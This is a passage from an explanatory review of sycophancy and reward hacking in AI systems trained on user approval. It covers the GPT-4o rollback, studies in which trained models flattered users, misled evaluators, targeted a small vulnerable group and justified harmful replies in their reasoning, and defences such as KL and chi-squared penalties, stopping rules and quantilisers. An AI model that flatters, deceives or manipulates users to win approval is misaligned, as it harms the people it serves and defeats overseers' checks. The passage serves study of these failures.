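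Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

Shapira's result shows how this could happen. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the primary signal scores corrections 0.3 higher than agreement, and the thumbs signal scores agreement 0.5 higher than corrections. If the thumbs signal has 30 per cent of the weight, the combined reward is 0.06 higher for corrections. At 50 per cent, it is 0.10 higher for agreement. If the base model agrees 40 per cent of the time and β = 5, training lowers agreement to 33 per cent with the first weighting and raises it to 52 per cent with the second. With both signals unchanged, training starts to increase agreement once the thumbs signal has more than 37.5 per cent of the weight.

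OpenAI did not publish the actual weights or a version of the model trained without the thumbs signal. It called its explanation an early assessment and wrote that each change "may have played a part". The episode is therefore good evidence that a markedly sycophantic model can get through a major developer's training and checks, but weaker evidence that thumbs ratings caused the sycophancy.

Memory could also have contributed. OpenAI had seen it worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later tested 14 other models and versions, including the original GPT-4o. Placing a short profile of the user just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The profiles described invented people, and the messages were designed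 to invite agreement, so the figures don't measure how often this happens in ordinary use.

### What OpenAI's checks missed

Before the release, OpenAI had run its standard tests of ability and behaviour, and the results generally looked good. It had also tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, judging by their ratings, their preferences between replies and how much they used the chatbot. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were not asked specifically about sycophancy, and none of the tests used to decide whether to release the update measured it. OpenAI went ahead because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

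The trial on users was poorly suited to finding this fault because it measured much the same reaction that the new signal rewarded. A reply that pleased someone by confirming their mistake would do well in both training and the trial. The expert testers were more useful because they could judge a reply by something other than whether they enjoyed it.

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behavioural problems, including those involving personality and deception, as reasons to block a release even when user trials look good. It also promised to give expert testers' impressions more weight and, in some cases, to let volunteers try an update first. In its first statement, it had promised to revise how it used feedback and to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That weighting would help when people come to regret a flattering answer, but not when someone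 stays satisfied with one for years, such as a man who believes he owes his brother nothing.

### Sycophancy before approval training

Approval is not the only possible source of sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three small open models whose developers had published a version from each stage of training. A model first learns to predict text. In supervised fine-tuning, it then learns to imitate example replies. Only after that do developers train it on preferences between replies. This table averages the scores of the three models:

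| Test of sycophancy | After text prediction | After example replies | After preferences | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer under pressure | 67.8% | 54.9% | 52.3% | 52.1% |
| Agrees with the user's opinions | 71.7% | 85.4% | 88.5% | 92.9% |
| Protects the user's self-image | 47.2% | 78.3% | 78.6% | 78.4% |

Most of the increase on the last two tests came from the example replies. Training on preferences increased sycophancy in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Yang and colleagues also looked for a pattern of internal activity associated with sycophancy and measured how strongly each training dataset produced it. The datasets that produced it most strongly consisted of example replies, which also made up far more of the training data than the preferences did. The researchers note that this association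 does not prove that those datasets caused the behaviour.

This is strong evidence against preference training being the main cause of sycophancy in these three models. It doesn't contradict Shapira's theorem, under which optimisation can raise or lower agreement depending on the reward. But a developer who fixed only the reward could still be left with a sycophantic model, because the model was already sycophantic before preference training.

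It is less clear how far the result applies to commercial chatbots. The models have 3 to 8 billion parameters, and their preference stage used direct methods without a separate reward model. Developers also often get example replies from existing models. If a chatbot trained on approval wrote some of them, a new model could learn to flatter by copying them, and in Yang's comparison the flattery would appear to come from the examples rather than from approval training.

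### Training a model to sound warm

*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) shows that example replies can have this effect even when nobody intends them to teach agreement. The researchers took real conversations between people and chatbots and had the chatbots' replies rewritten to sound warmer without changing their content. They fine-tuned five models, from the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 to GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies. The models learned by imitating these examples, without a reward model, so overoptimisation against a learned proxy cannot explain the results.

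The researchers compared each warm model with its original on general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models answered between 4 and 35 per cent of questions wrongly, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the probability of a wrong answer by 7.4 percentage points on average. The increase was 8.6 points on medical questions and 4.9 on general knowledge. (The paper's summary gives increases of 10 to 30 points, which is more than any of its task averages.)

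The difference between warm and original models depended on what else the user wrote:

| Addition to the question | Extra errors by warm models |
|---|---|
| None | 7.4 points |
| The user expresses sadness | 11.9 points |
| The user expresses admiration for or deference to the model | 5.2 points |
| The user states a wrong belief | 11 points |
| The user states a wrong belief and expresses emotion | 12.1 points |

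The man who cannot sleep after the quarrel is upset and has a mistaken belief about his debt, so a warm model is especially likely to agree with him.

Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest lost 8.6 points on one test. Their replies were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average increase in errors only from 7.4 to 7.0 points. The researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold style. These cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so fine-tuning alone does not explain the warm models' mistakes. However, the warm and cold replies may have differed in more than warmth.

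One explanation is that people often soften or withhold the truth to protect a relationship, so warmth and agreement tend to occur together in the text that models learn from. Training a model to produce more of one may then produce more of the other. If so, a reward for warmth could increase sycophancy even if no rater ever preferred a false reply. When the base model's agreeing replies also tend to be its warmer ones, they get higher rewards on average, so optimisation will favour agreement as well as warmth.

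## Can a system raise its score by changing the people who react?

Optimising for people's reactions would be unsafe even with a perfect predictor, because a system can also raise its score by changing the people who react. If nightly reassurance makes the man with the debt need more of it, a policy rewarded over several weeks can score higher by creating that need. His comfort is then a less reliable sign that a reply suited him, because it may instead result from how earlier replies changed him.

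### Shifting a taste can earn more than serving it

Suppose a man in debt talks to a support chatbot on two evenings. Each time, it either asks him candidly about the debt or reassures him. At first, candour gives him 6 points of comfort and reassurance gives him 4. His tastes stay the same if the chatbot is candid on the first evening. If it reassures him instead, he becomes dependent on reassurance, which gives him 9 points on the second evening, while candour gives him only 2.

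| First evening | Second evening | Comfort he feels | Value by his original tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candour | Candour | 12 | 12 |
| Candour | Reassurance | 10 | 10 |
| Reassurance | Candour | 6 | 10 |
| Reassurance | Reassurance | 13 | 8 |

A policy rewarded for total comfort will tend to learn to reassure him on both evenings. This earns one point more than constant candour but is the worst of the four plans by the tastes he started with. Over 30 evenings the advantage grows to 85 points, because constant reassurance earns 4 + 29 × 9 = 265 and constant candour earns 180. A policy rewarded for one evening at a time would choose candour on the first evening and have no reason to change afterwards.

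The policy can change a user without planning to, because the conversations that scored highest may be the ones in which the user came to depend on it.

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Micah Carroll and three co-authors found the same pattern in a simulated recommender, a system that chooses which items to show each user. They scored its recommendations by users' preferences at the time, their original preferences, and the preferences they would have had if the system had picked items at random. An ordinary recommender scored 7.49 by current preferences, but −0.08 by original preferences and −1.09 by those users would have had under random selection. With a penalty for shifting preferences, the scores were 5.28, 6.21 and 4.57. The penalty lowered the score by current preferences, which a company would normally measure, by about 30 per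 cent. The simulated users followed a programmed model of how preferences change, so the result shows that training can find and use such a shift if one is available, but doesn't show how easily real people's tastes change.

### Whose preferences should count?

Judging the chatbot by the man's original tastes assumes that those tastes deserve protection. But tastes also change for the better, and people pay teachers and therapists to help with that. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) looks for a general rule for such cases and concludes that there may not be a simple one.

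They describe a person as having a cognitive state, θ, which includes preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how the person evaluates what the system does. Each action can change θ as well as the outside world. If the system collects reactions as they happen, it maximises:

total reward = R_θ₀(first action) + R_θ₁(second action) + R_θ₂(third action) + …

Here R_θ is the evaluation by a person in state θ. The people doing the evaluating are partly the result of earlier actions.

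In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. The first exposure scores −100 because Bob dislikes it, but it turns him into a believer, and every later exposure scores 100. The total over *h* steps is −100 + 100(*h* − 1), so influencing him scores higher than leaving him alone if there are at least three steps. No policy is best by the standards of both the original Bob and the believer, because the original Bob would want the system never to show him such material, even if he became a believer, and the believer would want it always to do so.

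Most of us would side with the original Bob. But Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers also fit a story in which the influence seems welcome, such as one where Bob is a pupil who hates his first piano lesson and loves the rest. We can't tell the two stories apart from the numbers, so someone has to judge which changes in a person are legitimate.

They compare eight possible standards, each of which fails in some case:

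| Standard | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The person's evaluation at each moment | Rewards turning people into ones who are easier to please |
| The person's evaluation at the end | Ignores every earlier objection, provided that the person ends up approving |
| The person's evaluation at the start | Can hold people to views they would have outgrown |
| The evaluations the person would have had without the system | Gives up on helping people to improve their preferences further |
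| Evaluation at each moment, with any influence on the person forbidden | May permit little except doing nothing |
| Evaluation at each moment, looking only one step ahead | Still permits quick forms of influence, and limits what the system can do |
| One set of preferences chosen as the right one | Somebody has to choose it |
| No possible version of the person may judge the outcome worse than having no system | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

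A system can change someone even by serving his initial preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. A system that served this ambition would encourage him to write and to keep writing, although he would dislike the life once he became a poet.

Carroll and colleagues also argue that existing methods apply some of these standards without anyone having chosen them. Recommenders trained on clicks come close to using the person's evaluation at each moment. Raters who compare finished replies give their evaluation at the end, when the replies may already have persuaded them. A reward model that is trained once and never updated keeps scoring replies by the reactions people had when developers collected the data. It gives no extra credit when users change, which removes part of the incentive to change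 them, but a system trained on it can still change them by accident. Retraining on new ratings may then build that change into the reward model, since the changed users supply the ratings. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that these comparisons rely on simplifying assumptions.

Looking fewer steps ahead would protect Bob, because influencing him raises the reward only from the third step. But a short horizon doesn't always help. Clickbait earns an immediate click but makes users trust later recommendations less, and a system that looks only one step ahead doesn't account for that loss of trust. This was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. Longer horizons can also favour changing people, as Carroll and colleagues prove for people who can shift once, irreversibly, from one set of preferences to another. If the best average reward after the shift is higher than the best without it,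 every optimal policy causes the shift once the horizon is long enough.

The toy examples show that each of the eight standards can fail, but not how often it would. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic because people manage, without a theory, to help friends whose wishes change, and most of us accept how they do it.

### Training on users' own ratings

A chatbot rated by its own users has information about the person who will rate it, which a chatbot rated by strangers usually lacks. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested how a model uses this information. The study used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the kind of signal OpenAI added in a GPT-4o update that it later withdrew.

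Their policy was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users. In each round, the policy held conversations and the researchers trained it on the best- and worst-rated ones. The updated policy then began the next round. The conversations resembled therapy sessions, travel bookings, requests for advice about a risky choice, and political discussions.

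Harmful behaviour emerged within a few rounds and became more extreme, but for different reasons in different settings. In the therapy-like conversations, users already wanted to do something harmful and gave high ratings for support, so their ratings were a poor measure of what was good for them. In the booking conversations, users could not see that a booking had failed when they rated the chatbot. Only the advice setting clearly involved changing what users did. Users began undecided. Those who made the harmful choice had a good experience in the short term and tended to rate the rest of the conversation more highly, so the policy learned to make that choice much more likely. Williams and colleagues call the advice set-up unrealistic.

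They then made most of the therapy users respond well to sound advice and only a minority to harmful support. Even when the minority was 2 per cent, the policy learned to recognise these users from background information and treated the others appropriately. It could do so even if that information didn't describe them as gullible. A developer who read 100 conversations at random would find about two with such users.

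Scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often changed little after training, and in the 2 per cent case they did not differ from the original model's. Adding safety examples, up to 75 per cent of the training data, improved these scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Using a second model to remove problematic conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, it stopped an obvious form of deception, but the policy learned a subtler one.

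The researchers also had one trained policy write out its reasoning before replying. It almost always justified harmful replies as good for the user. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its reply, but a reviewer who relied on it here would have been wrongly reassured about the harmful replies.

Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful. But all the ratings came from simulated users whose tastes the researchers specified. The policy could exploit a vulnerable group as small as 2 per cent of these users, but that figure is not an estimate of how many people are vulnerable. The experiments also do not cover gradual change, because nearly all the training involved conversations of one or two turns. When the researchers tried up to ten turns, training became unstable and produced no clear increase in harm.

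### When real people judge the answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, 2024) used human evaluators and questions with known answers to measure approval and correctness separately. In a reading task, a model with 7 billion parameters chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In a programming task, another small model wrote code. The researchers trained each model with reinforcement learning and had people judge outputs from before and after training, without telling them which was which.

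The 35 evaluators in the reading task had three minutes per question, and the 10 computing students in the programming task had ten. The researchers tried two reward models for the reading task, one trained on public votes from Chatbot Arena and one on people's judgements of similar arguments. For the programming task, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded code that passed the two simplest tests. They chose this reward because students in a pilot study had mostly relied on simple tests of their own.

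| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

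Correctness barely improved in any of the three. Guessing between the two answers in the reading task would produce an error rate of 50 per cent, so 58.5 per cent is worse than guessing. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the result can't be due to the model attempting harder questions.

In the programming task, evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's code (558 seconds against 540) and ran slightly more tests, so they had not become careless. Error rates rose for at least 71 per cent of evaluators in every case, which is too many to blame on a few gullible people. Training on actual correctness produced a model that was right more often and, when it was wrong, misled people far less. This suggests that the reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

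Real approval rose along with the reward, so the proxies here predicted the human reaction well enough. The evaluators still wanted correct answers, and earned more for identifying them. But their beliefs about the particular answers they were judging changed, so their approval became a worse sign of correctness. More time would probably have exposed some of the mistakes, but Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limit. They tested only two tasks, with models that are small by current standards.

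They also tried a detection method that had been almost perfect at spotting flawed code from a model deliberately trained to deceive. It did little better than chance on their own model, so success at detecting deliberately trained deception may be weak evidence that a method can detect deception that training produces unintentionally.

### How agreement changes people's view of a quarrel

When someone asks a chatbot whether he behaved badly, the answer can change how he sees his own conduct and what he does next. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) reports three experiments that measured this effect in 2,405 people.

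A preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) with the same title describes two of them in detail. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute in which a Reddit forum had found the narrator at fault. They read an AI reply that either affirmed the narrator's actions or agreed with the forum. In the other, 800 people recalled a conflict of their own and discussed it for eight rounds with a chatbot that the researchers had set up either to affirm them or not. Everybody then answered on scales from 1 to 7. The table compares the affirming AI with the non-affirming one.

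| | Imagined dispute | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | 2.04 points higher (62%) | 1.04 points higher (25%) |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 1.45 points lower (28%) | 0.49 points lower (10%) |
| Rated quality of the replies | 9% higher | 9% higher |

People also trusted the affirming AI more and were more willing to use it again. The effects remained after the researchers adjusted for personality, demographics and attitudes to AI. A warm tone does not seem to explain them. ScienceAlert's *AI Is Giving You Bad Advice to Make You Feel Validated* reports that delivering the same content more neutrally made no difference. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* reports that telling participants the response came from an AI did not reduce the effects either. One possible explanation is that the affirming replies mentioned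 the other person and their point of view less often.

If the man who shouted at his brother talks to a chatbot like this, he may come away more certain that he did nothing wrong. A proxy that predicted how he would judge himself would then be accurate, and the chatbot would have got its score by changing his judgement.

The researchers made the chatbot affirming on purpose, so these experiments don't show that training would discover such a strategy. But the replies that changed people's view of a conflict also got better ratings, so training on ratings would favour them. The experiments compared the affirming chatbot with a second chatbot, which may account for part of the difference by making people more self-critical. In the experiment on real conflicts, nobody had independently judged who was at fault, so some of those who felt less inclined to apologise may have had nothing to apologise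 for. The researchers asked people straight afterwards what they intended to do, and did not check whether they later made up.

ScienceAlert reports that none of the AI companies commented directly on the *Science* paper when it appeared, though Anthropic and OpenAI pointed to their recent work on reducing sycophancy. In KIOS's *AI's a suck up* (2026), Ishtiaque Ahmed, a computer scientist who wasn't involved in the paper, compares sycophantic chatbots to social media because both learn what keeps a particular person engaged.

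### Facebook's feed

Facebook orders the posts in each user's feed partly by predicting how that user will react to them. Until 2016 the main one-click reaction was the "like". The company then added emojis for "love", "haha", "wow", "sad" and "angry". From 2017 its ranking formula counted each emoji as five likes, as Merrill and Oremus (2021) revealed in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, a *Washington Post* report based on internal documents.

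According to Nieman Lab (2021), the company reasoned that choosing an emoji takes more effort than clicking "like", so it indicates a stronger emotional impression. But Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, acknowledged that people could use the reactions to express dislike. A post could therefore rise in the feed because readers hated it. This conflicted with the company's stated aim. When it changed the feed in January 2018 to favour friends, family and groups over publishers, it presented the change as making Facebook "good for people", as Nieman Lab reported in *Facebook drastically changes News Feed to make it "good for people"* (2018).

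A Facebook employee warned early on that the weights could produce more controversial than agreeable content and inadvertently encourage spam, abuse and clickbait, according to The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight*. Publishers who learned what the formula rewarded had a reason to make people angry, and doing so would be adversarial Goodhart. Internal research later found that posts with many angry reactions were more likely to contain misinformation, toxic content or low-quality news. This alone doesn't show that publishers had adapted, because some may have been posting such material all along. According to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, Facebook reduced the weight of the angry emoji, which limited the spread of this content, and eventually set it to zero. Surveys had also shown that users disliked seeing angry faces on their own posts.

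Critics of the *Washington Post* report thought it exaggerated the role of anger. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objected to its headline. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, pointed out that every emoji had the same extra weight and that people used "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry", so "love" contributed 25 to 30 times as many points overall. This is a good reply to the claim that the formula mainly promoted anger, but a weaker defence of the formula itself, because the ratio varied widely between posts, and Nieman Lab reports that angry reactions dominated many pages.

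Reaction counts also depend on what the platform shows people. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) analyses more than 5 million posts from 40 news organisations. Reactions to these posts fell by 78 per cent between 2021 and 2024, when Facebook's parent company, Meta, was giving news less prominence. Reactions to a comparison group of other pages rose over the same period. Reactions to news increased again after Meta ended the policy in 2025. A model trained only on the 2024 reactions might have learned that people had lost interest in news, when they had mostly stopped seeing it.

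Facebook also tried predicting a more considered judgement. It asked users whether posts they had seen were "good for the world" or "bad for the world", and found that they were more likely to consider widely seen posts bad. Its engineers trained a model to predict the "bad" answers and moved the posts it identified down the feed. The *New York Times* reported in *Roiled by election, Facebook struggles to balance civility and growth* (November 2020) that objectionable posts became less visible, but people opened Facebook less often. An internal memo quoted in SFist's *Facebook grapples with how misinformation and hate speech are very profitable* (2020) called the results "good except that it led to a decrease in sessions" and added that this had led the team to try something else.

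The executives quoted in the *New York Times* were answering questions about a separate set of changes that Facebook had made around the 2020 election and some employees wanted to keep. Guy Rosen, who was in charge of cleaning up the platform, said there had never been a plan to make them permanent. John Hegeman, who oversaw the feed, said the company would learn from the experiments even if it reversed them.

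The survey and the session count both came from Facebook's users, but they could point in opposite directions without anyone's preferences changing, because the survey measured what people thought of a post when asked and the session count measured how often they came back. People may have opened Facebook less because the new feed bored them or because they felt less compelled to check it, and the session count would be the same either way.

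## Does optimising less hard prevent the failure?

Developers can use an imperfect reward model but limit how strongly they optimise for its scores. Wang and colleagues attribute reward hacking to three forces: developers compress many human values into one score, training optimises heavily for that score, and the policy and its evaluator adapt to each other. Optimising less hard weakens the second force but doesn't improve the score itself. It therefore helps most when the replies that serve users worst are also the ones that take the most optimisation to find.

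### The KL penalty

The standard way to limit optimisation is to penalise the model's KL divergence from the base model. A reward model usually learns from replies much like the base model's, so it should be most accurate on similar replies. Some developers adjust the penalty's weight during training to keep the divergence near a target.

In Gans's example, a price of 1/40 left users better off, while 1/400 made nearly every reply flattering. A developer would have to choose the price without seeing which replies were good.

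Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that how well the penalty protects depends on the tail of the proxy's error. If the error is light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value is also light-tailed but has no upper limit, weakening the penalty makes true value rise without limit. If the error is heavy-tailed, some policies can reach arbitrarily high proxy scores while staying arbitrarily close to the base model, yet their replies are on average no better than the base model's.

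Such a policy behaves like the base model nearly all the time and occasionally gives an enormously overrated reply. Suppose the share of base replies that score above *t* is 1/*t*³, which is a heavy tail. A policy could make those replies more common, so that they appear 10/*t* of the time:

| Favoured replies score above | Share in base model | Share in new policy | Rise in average score | KL divergence |
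|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 1 in 10 | about 15 | 1.06 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 | about 15 | 0.15 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10^18 | 1 in 100,000 | about 15 | 0.0003 |

If the scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, raising the average by 15 would take a divergence of at least 112.5.

The catastrophe in the paper's title is that optimisation achieves nothing, which doesn't necessarily harm users much. In the last row, 99,999 users in 100,000 would get the same sort of reply as before. But a developer would see the score rise a lot with almost no divergence, and could easily conclude that training had gone well.

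Training may never find such a policy. Kwa and colleagues think the score and the divergence will more likely grow together under an ordinary penalty. They are more worried about a fixed cap on divergence, because a policy that has reached the cap may gain most by making its overrated replies more extreme while letting the others get worse. A bounded score, such as RLVER's maximum of 100, rules out this failure but can cause other problems. For example, a share-trading system with bounded rewards would be penalised no more for a ruinous loss than for a large one.

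### Do reward models have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Scores for random text and for ordinary chatbot replies mostly looked like bell curves, though one result was ambiguous. They also searched for text that the larger model would overrate. The best text they found scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but the base model was extraordinarily unlikely to write it. A policy that used this text 1 per cent of the time would raise its average score by about 0.02 at a divergence of 13.35, compared with about 10 for best-of-60,000 sampling.

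This is reassuring about those two models, although no search can cover every possible text. In OpenAI's 2022 experiments, however, true reward fell under heavy optimisation, which should not happen if the error is light-tailed and independent of true value. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors were not independent.

A variation on one of their examples shows how much this matters. Suppose true comfort follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The proxy scores replies more than 1 point from the average exactly right. It adds an error to the rest, the middling replies, that averages zero and has a standard deviation of 2. About one reply in 800 is then a middling one that scores above 6, while only one in a billion has true comfort above 6. Nearly all the replies that score above 6 are therefore middling, even though neither true comfort nor the error has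 a heavy tail and the proxy is right on average at every level of comfort.

Errors in predicting human reactions probably depend on the kind of reply, so the KL penalty is not guaranteed to prevent the failure when an AI optimises those predictions. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the penalty cannot be the only reason training on imperfect reward models has worked as well as it has.

### The chi-squared penalty

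In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) propose penalising chi-squared divergence (χ²), which rises faster than KL divergence when a rare reply becomes common. Both use the ratio of each reply's new probability to its old one. KL averages the natural logarithm of this ratio, while χ² averages the ratio itself and subtracts 1. If a reply becomes 50 times as common, the value averaged is 50 for χ² but only 3.9 for KL.

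They prove a lower limit on the true result:

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × (gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

Both gains are in standard deviations, measured on the base model's replies, and *r* is the correlation between proxy and true reward on those replies. In Gans's example *r* is 0.88 and the base model's mean acceptability is 0.743. The formula gives these guarantees for the policies in his table:

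| β | KL divergence | χ² | Guaranteed mean acceptability | Actual mean acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.67 | 1.0 | 0.831 | 0.857 |
| 160 | 1.62 | 12.0 | 0.645 | 0.650 |
| 400 | 3.84 | 48.2 | 0.375 | 0.404 |

As β rises from 40 to 160, the flattering reply's share of responses rises from 8 to 50 per cent. KL divergence slightly more than doubles, while χ² increases more than elevenfold. If the policy is instead trained to maximise the guaranteed result, it gives the candid reply 95 per cent of the time and the flattering one 5 per cent. Its mean acceptability is then 0.875, compared with at most 0.862 under any KL penalty in this example. But flattery is still two and a half times as common as in the base model.

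The guarantee requires that the proxy correlate positively with the true reward on ordinary replies, and that the developer know how strongly. If the true reward is the man's welfare, the developer has to measure welfare on a sample of base replies to find the correlation, *r*. If the developer used other people's ratings instead, the guarantee would cover only ratings.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalty on a chatbot, with a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one in place of the true reward. Higher scores are better:

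| Training | True reward |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | 16.37 |
| No penalty | 9.16 |
| KL penalty | 16.81 |
| χ² penalty | 16.94 |

Each penalty prevented a very large loss. χ² outperformed KL by 0.13, less than the variation between KL runs, though the χ² runs were more consistent. Both results use the best of several penalty strengths, and a developer who can't observe the true reward would have trouble identifying it. The researchers found that the larger reward model could also be exploited under enough optimisation pressure, so they did not train a policy on it for comparison.

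### Small changes that add up

A penalty on each action's difference from the base policy can miss a change that builds up gradually. Laidlaw and colleagues tested this with a simulated diabetes patient, using a proxy that put too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy could give slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step and still leave the patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range.

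They therefore also penalised a policy for reaching different situations from the base policy, using a second network to estimate the size of the difference. The base policy's true reward was −72.6 (in thousands of points). Penalties on actions alone gave −73.4 with KL and −74.8 with χ², so training brought no benefit. A χ² penalty on situations and actions together gave −47.6, close to the −43.4 from training on the true reward.

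The two kinds of penalty are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single reply, but they differ over a longer relationship. A chatbot could reassure the man a little more each evening, always with words the base model might well have used, until he depended on it in a way that users of the base model rarely do. A penalty on situations could discourage this, but only if the developer had some measure of his dependence, which the text of one evening's conversation may not reveal.

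### When to stop

Developers can also stop training before the true reward starts to fall. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) explain geometrically why the true reward tends to rise before it falls, and use that explanation to derive a rule for when to stop.

"Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning" represents each policy as a point whose coordinates record how often it takes each action in each situation. The possible policies form a solid shape with flat faces. A reward is a direction in this space, and the angle between the proxy reward's direction and the true reward's measures how much the two disagree. If the angle is below 90 degrees, moving in the proxy's direction at first raises both rewards. Eventually the policy reaches a face and has to move along it, which still raises the proxy reward but may lower the true one.

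Suppose a chatbot can vary only its practical help and its flattery, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A unit of help adds 3 to both the proxy reward and the true reward. A unit of flattery adds 1 to the proxy reward and subtracts 1 from the true reward. Training at first increases help three times as fast as flattery, because this is the steepest way to raise the proxy reward. The true reward therefore rises too. Once help reaches 1, only more flattery can raise the proxy reward, so further training lowers the true reward.

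The rule is to stop when:

gain in proxy reward per unit of distance < sin θ × the steepest possible gain

Here θ is the largest angle the developer thinks possible. In the example the true angle is about 37 degrees and the steepest gain is √(3² + 1²) = 3.16, so the threshold is 0.6 × 3.16 = 1.9. The gain is 3.16 until help runs out and 1 after that, so training stops where the true reward peaks. A developer who assumed an angle of 10 degrees would use a threshold of 0.55 and let the flattery continue.

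Karwowski and colleagues ran 30,400 trials in small simulated worlds, such as grids up to 14 squares wide. Without the rule, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of trials. With it, the true reward never fell, but the policies lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the world. The rule is pessimistic by design and stops as soon as some possible true reward within the angle could be falling, even if the actual one would have kept rising.

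The researchers had created both rewards, so they could calculate the angle. Developers could estimate it by having experts judge the true quality of a policy's behaviour. For the support chatbot, this means finding out how users are getting on, which is the expense the proxy was supposed to avoid. But checking a few versions of the policy would cost much less than checking every reply, and the developer could stop optimising when users were doing worse.

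### Picking at random from the top

A quantiliser picks at random from the top fraction *q* of the base policy's actions, ranked by score, instead of looking for the best-scoring one. Jessica Taylor proposed the method while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises her results. With *q* = 0.01, a chatbot could draw 1,000 replies from the base model and send one of the ten highest-scoring, chosen at random.

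Replies in the top 1 per cent become 100 times as likely as before, and all others drop to zero. No reply becomes more than 100 times as likely, so no cost that the score leaves out can become more than 100 times as large on average:

expected cost ≤ base model's expected cost / q

Suppose the base model tells one user in 10,000 to ignore a court summons about a debt, and each such reply costs the user £5,000. The expected cost is 50p per reply. In the worst case, the reward model ranks all the replies that give this advice in its top 1 per cent. A quantiliser that samples from that top 1 per cent then gives the advice to one user in 100, at an expected cost of £50 per reply. A system that always chose the highest-scoring reply might give it to everyone.

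Best-of-100 has the same guarantee, because drawing 100 replies can make any given reply at most 100 times as likely to appear. But its choice averages the 99.0th percentile of the proxy score, while the quantiliser's averages the 99.5th. Taylor proved that no method gets a higher expected score than the quantiliser under the same limit.

The LessWrong post *when to use quantilization* sets out what the guarantee assumes. Any effects the score omits must be harmful, and the average harm under the base policy must be small enough that a hundredfold increase would be tolerable. But base replies may also have good effects that the score omits, such as a plain sentence that gets someone to see a doctor. Choosing only from the top 1 per cent could remove these effects, and if they can be arbitrarily large, only copying the base policy is sure to be safe. If the hidden loss cannot exceed a known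 amount, choosing the highest score may be the better option. According to the post, experiments are needed to establish which real tasks satisfy the assumptions.

MIRI adds that ordinary quantilisers do badly in repeated games. Suppose a user is harmed only after three particular replies in a row, and the base model gives each of them one time in 100. The sequence then occurs once in a million conversations. A quantiliser that chose each reply separately with *q* = 0.01 could produce it every time, if those replies were the top 1 per cent at each step. Dependence on reassurance could build up this way, since it takes many evenings to develop.

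A similar method, soft best-of-N, spreads its choice over several high-scoring candidates, favouring those with higher scores. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested it on models that control robots from camera images and instructions. Without any selection, the robots completed 43.8 per cent of tasks safely. With 75 candidates for each choice, good settings raised this by about 8 or 9 percentage points, but very soft selection lost most of the gain. No single setting was best for both completing tasks safely and avoiding violations under every type of error, and the researchers call the method "a modest mitigation".

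### Several reward models instead of one

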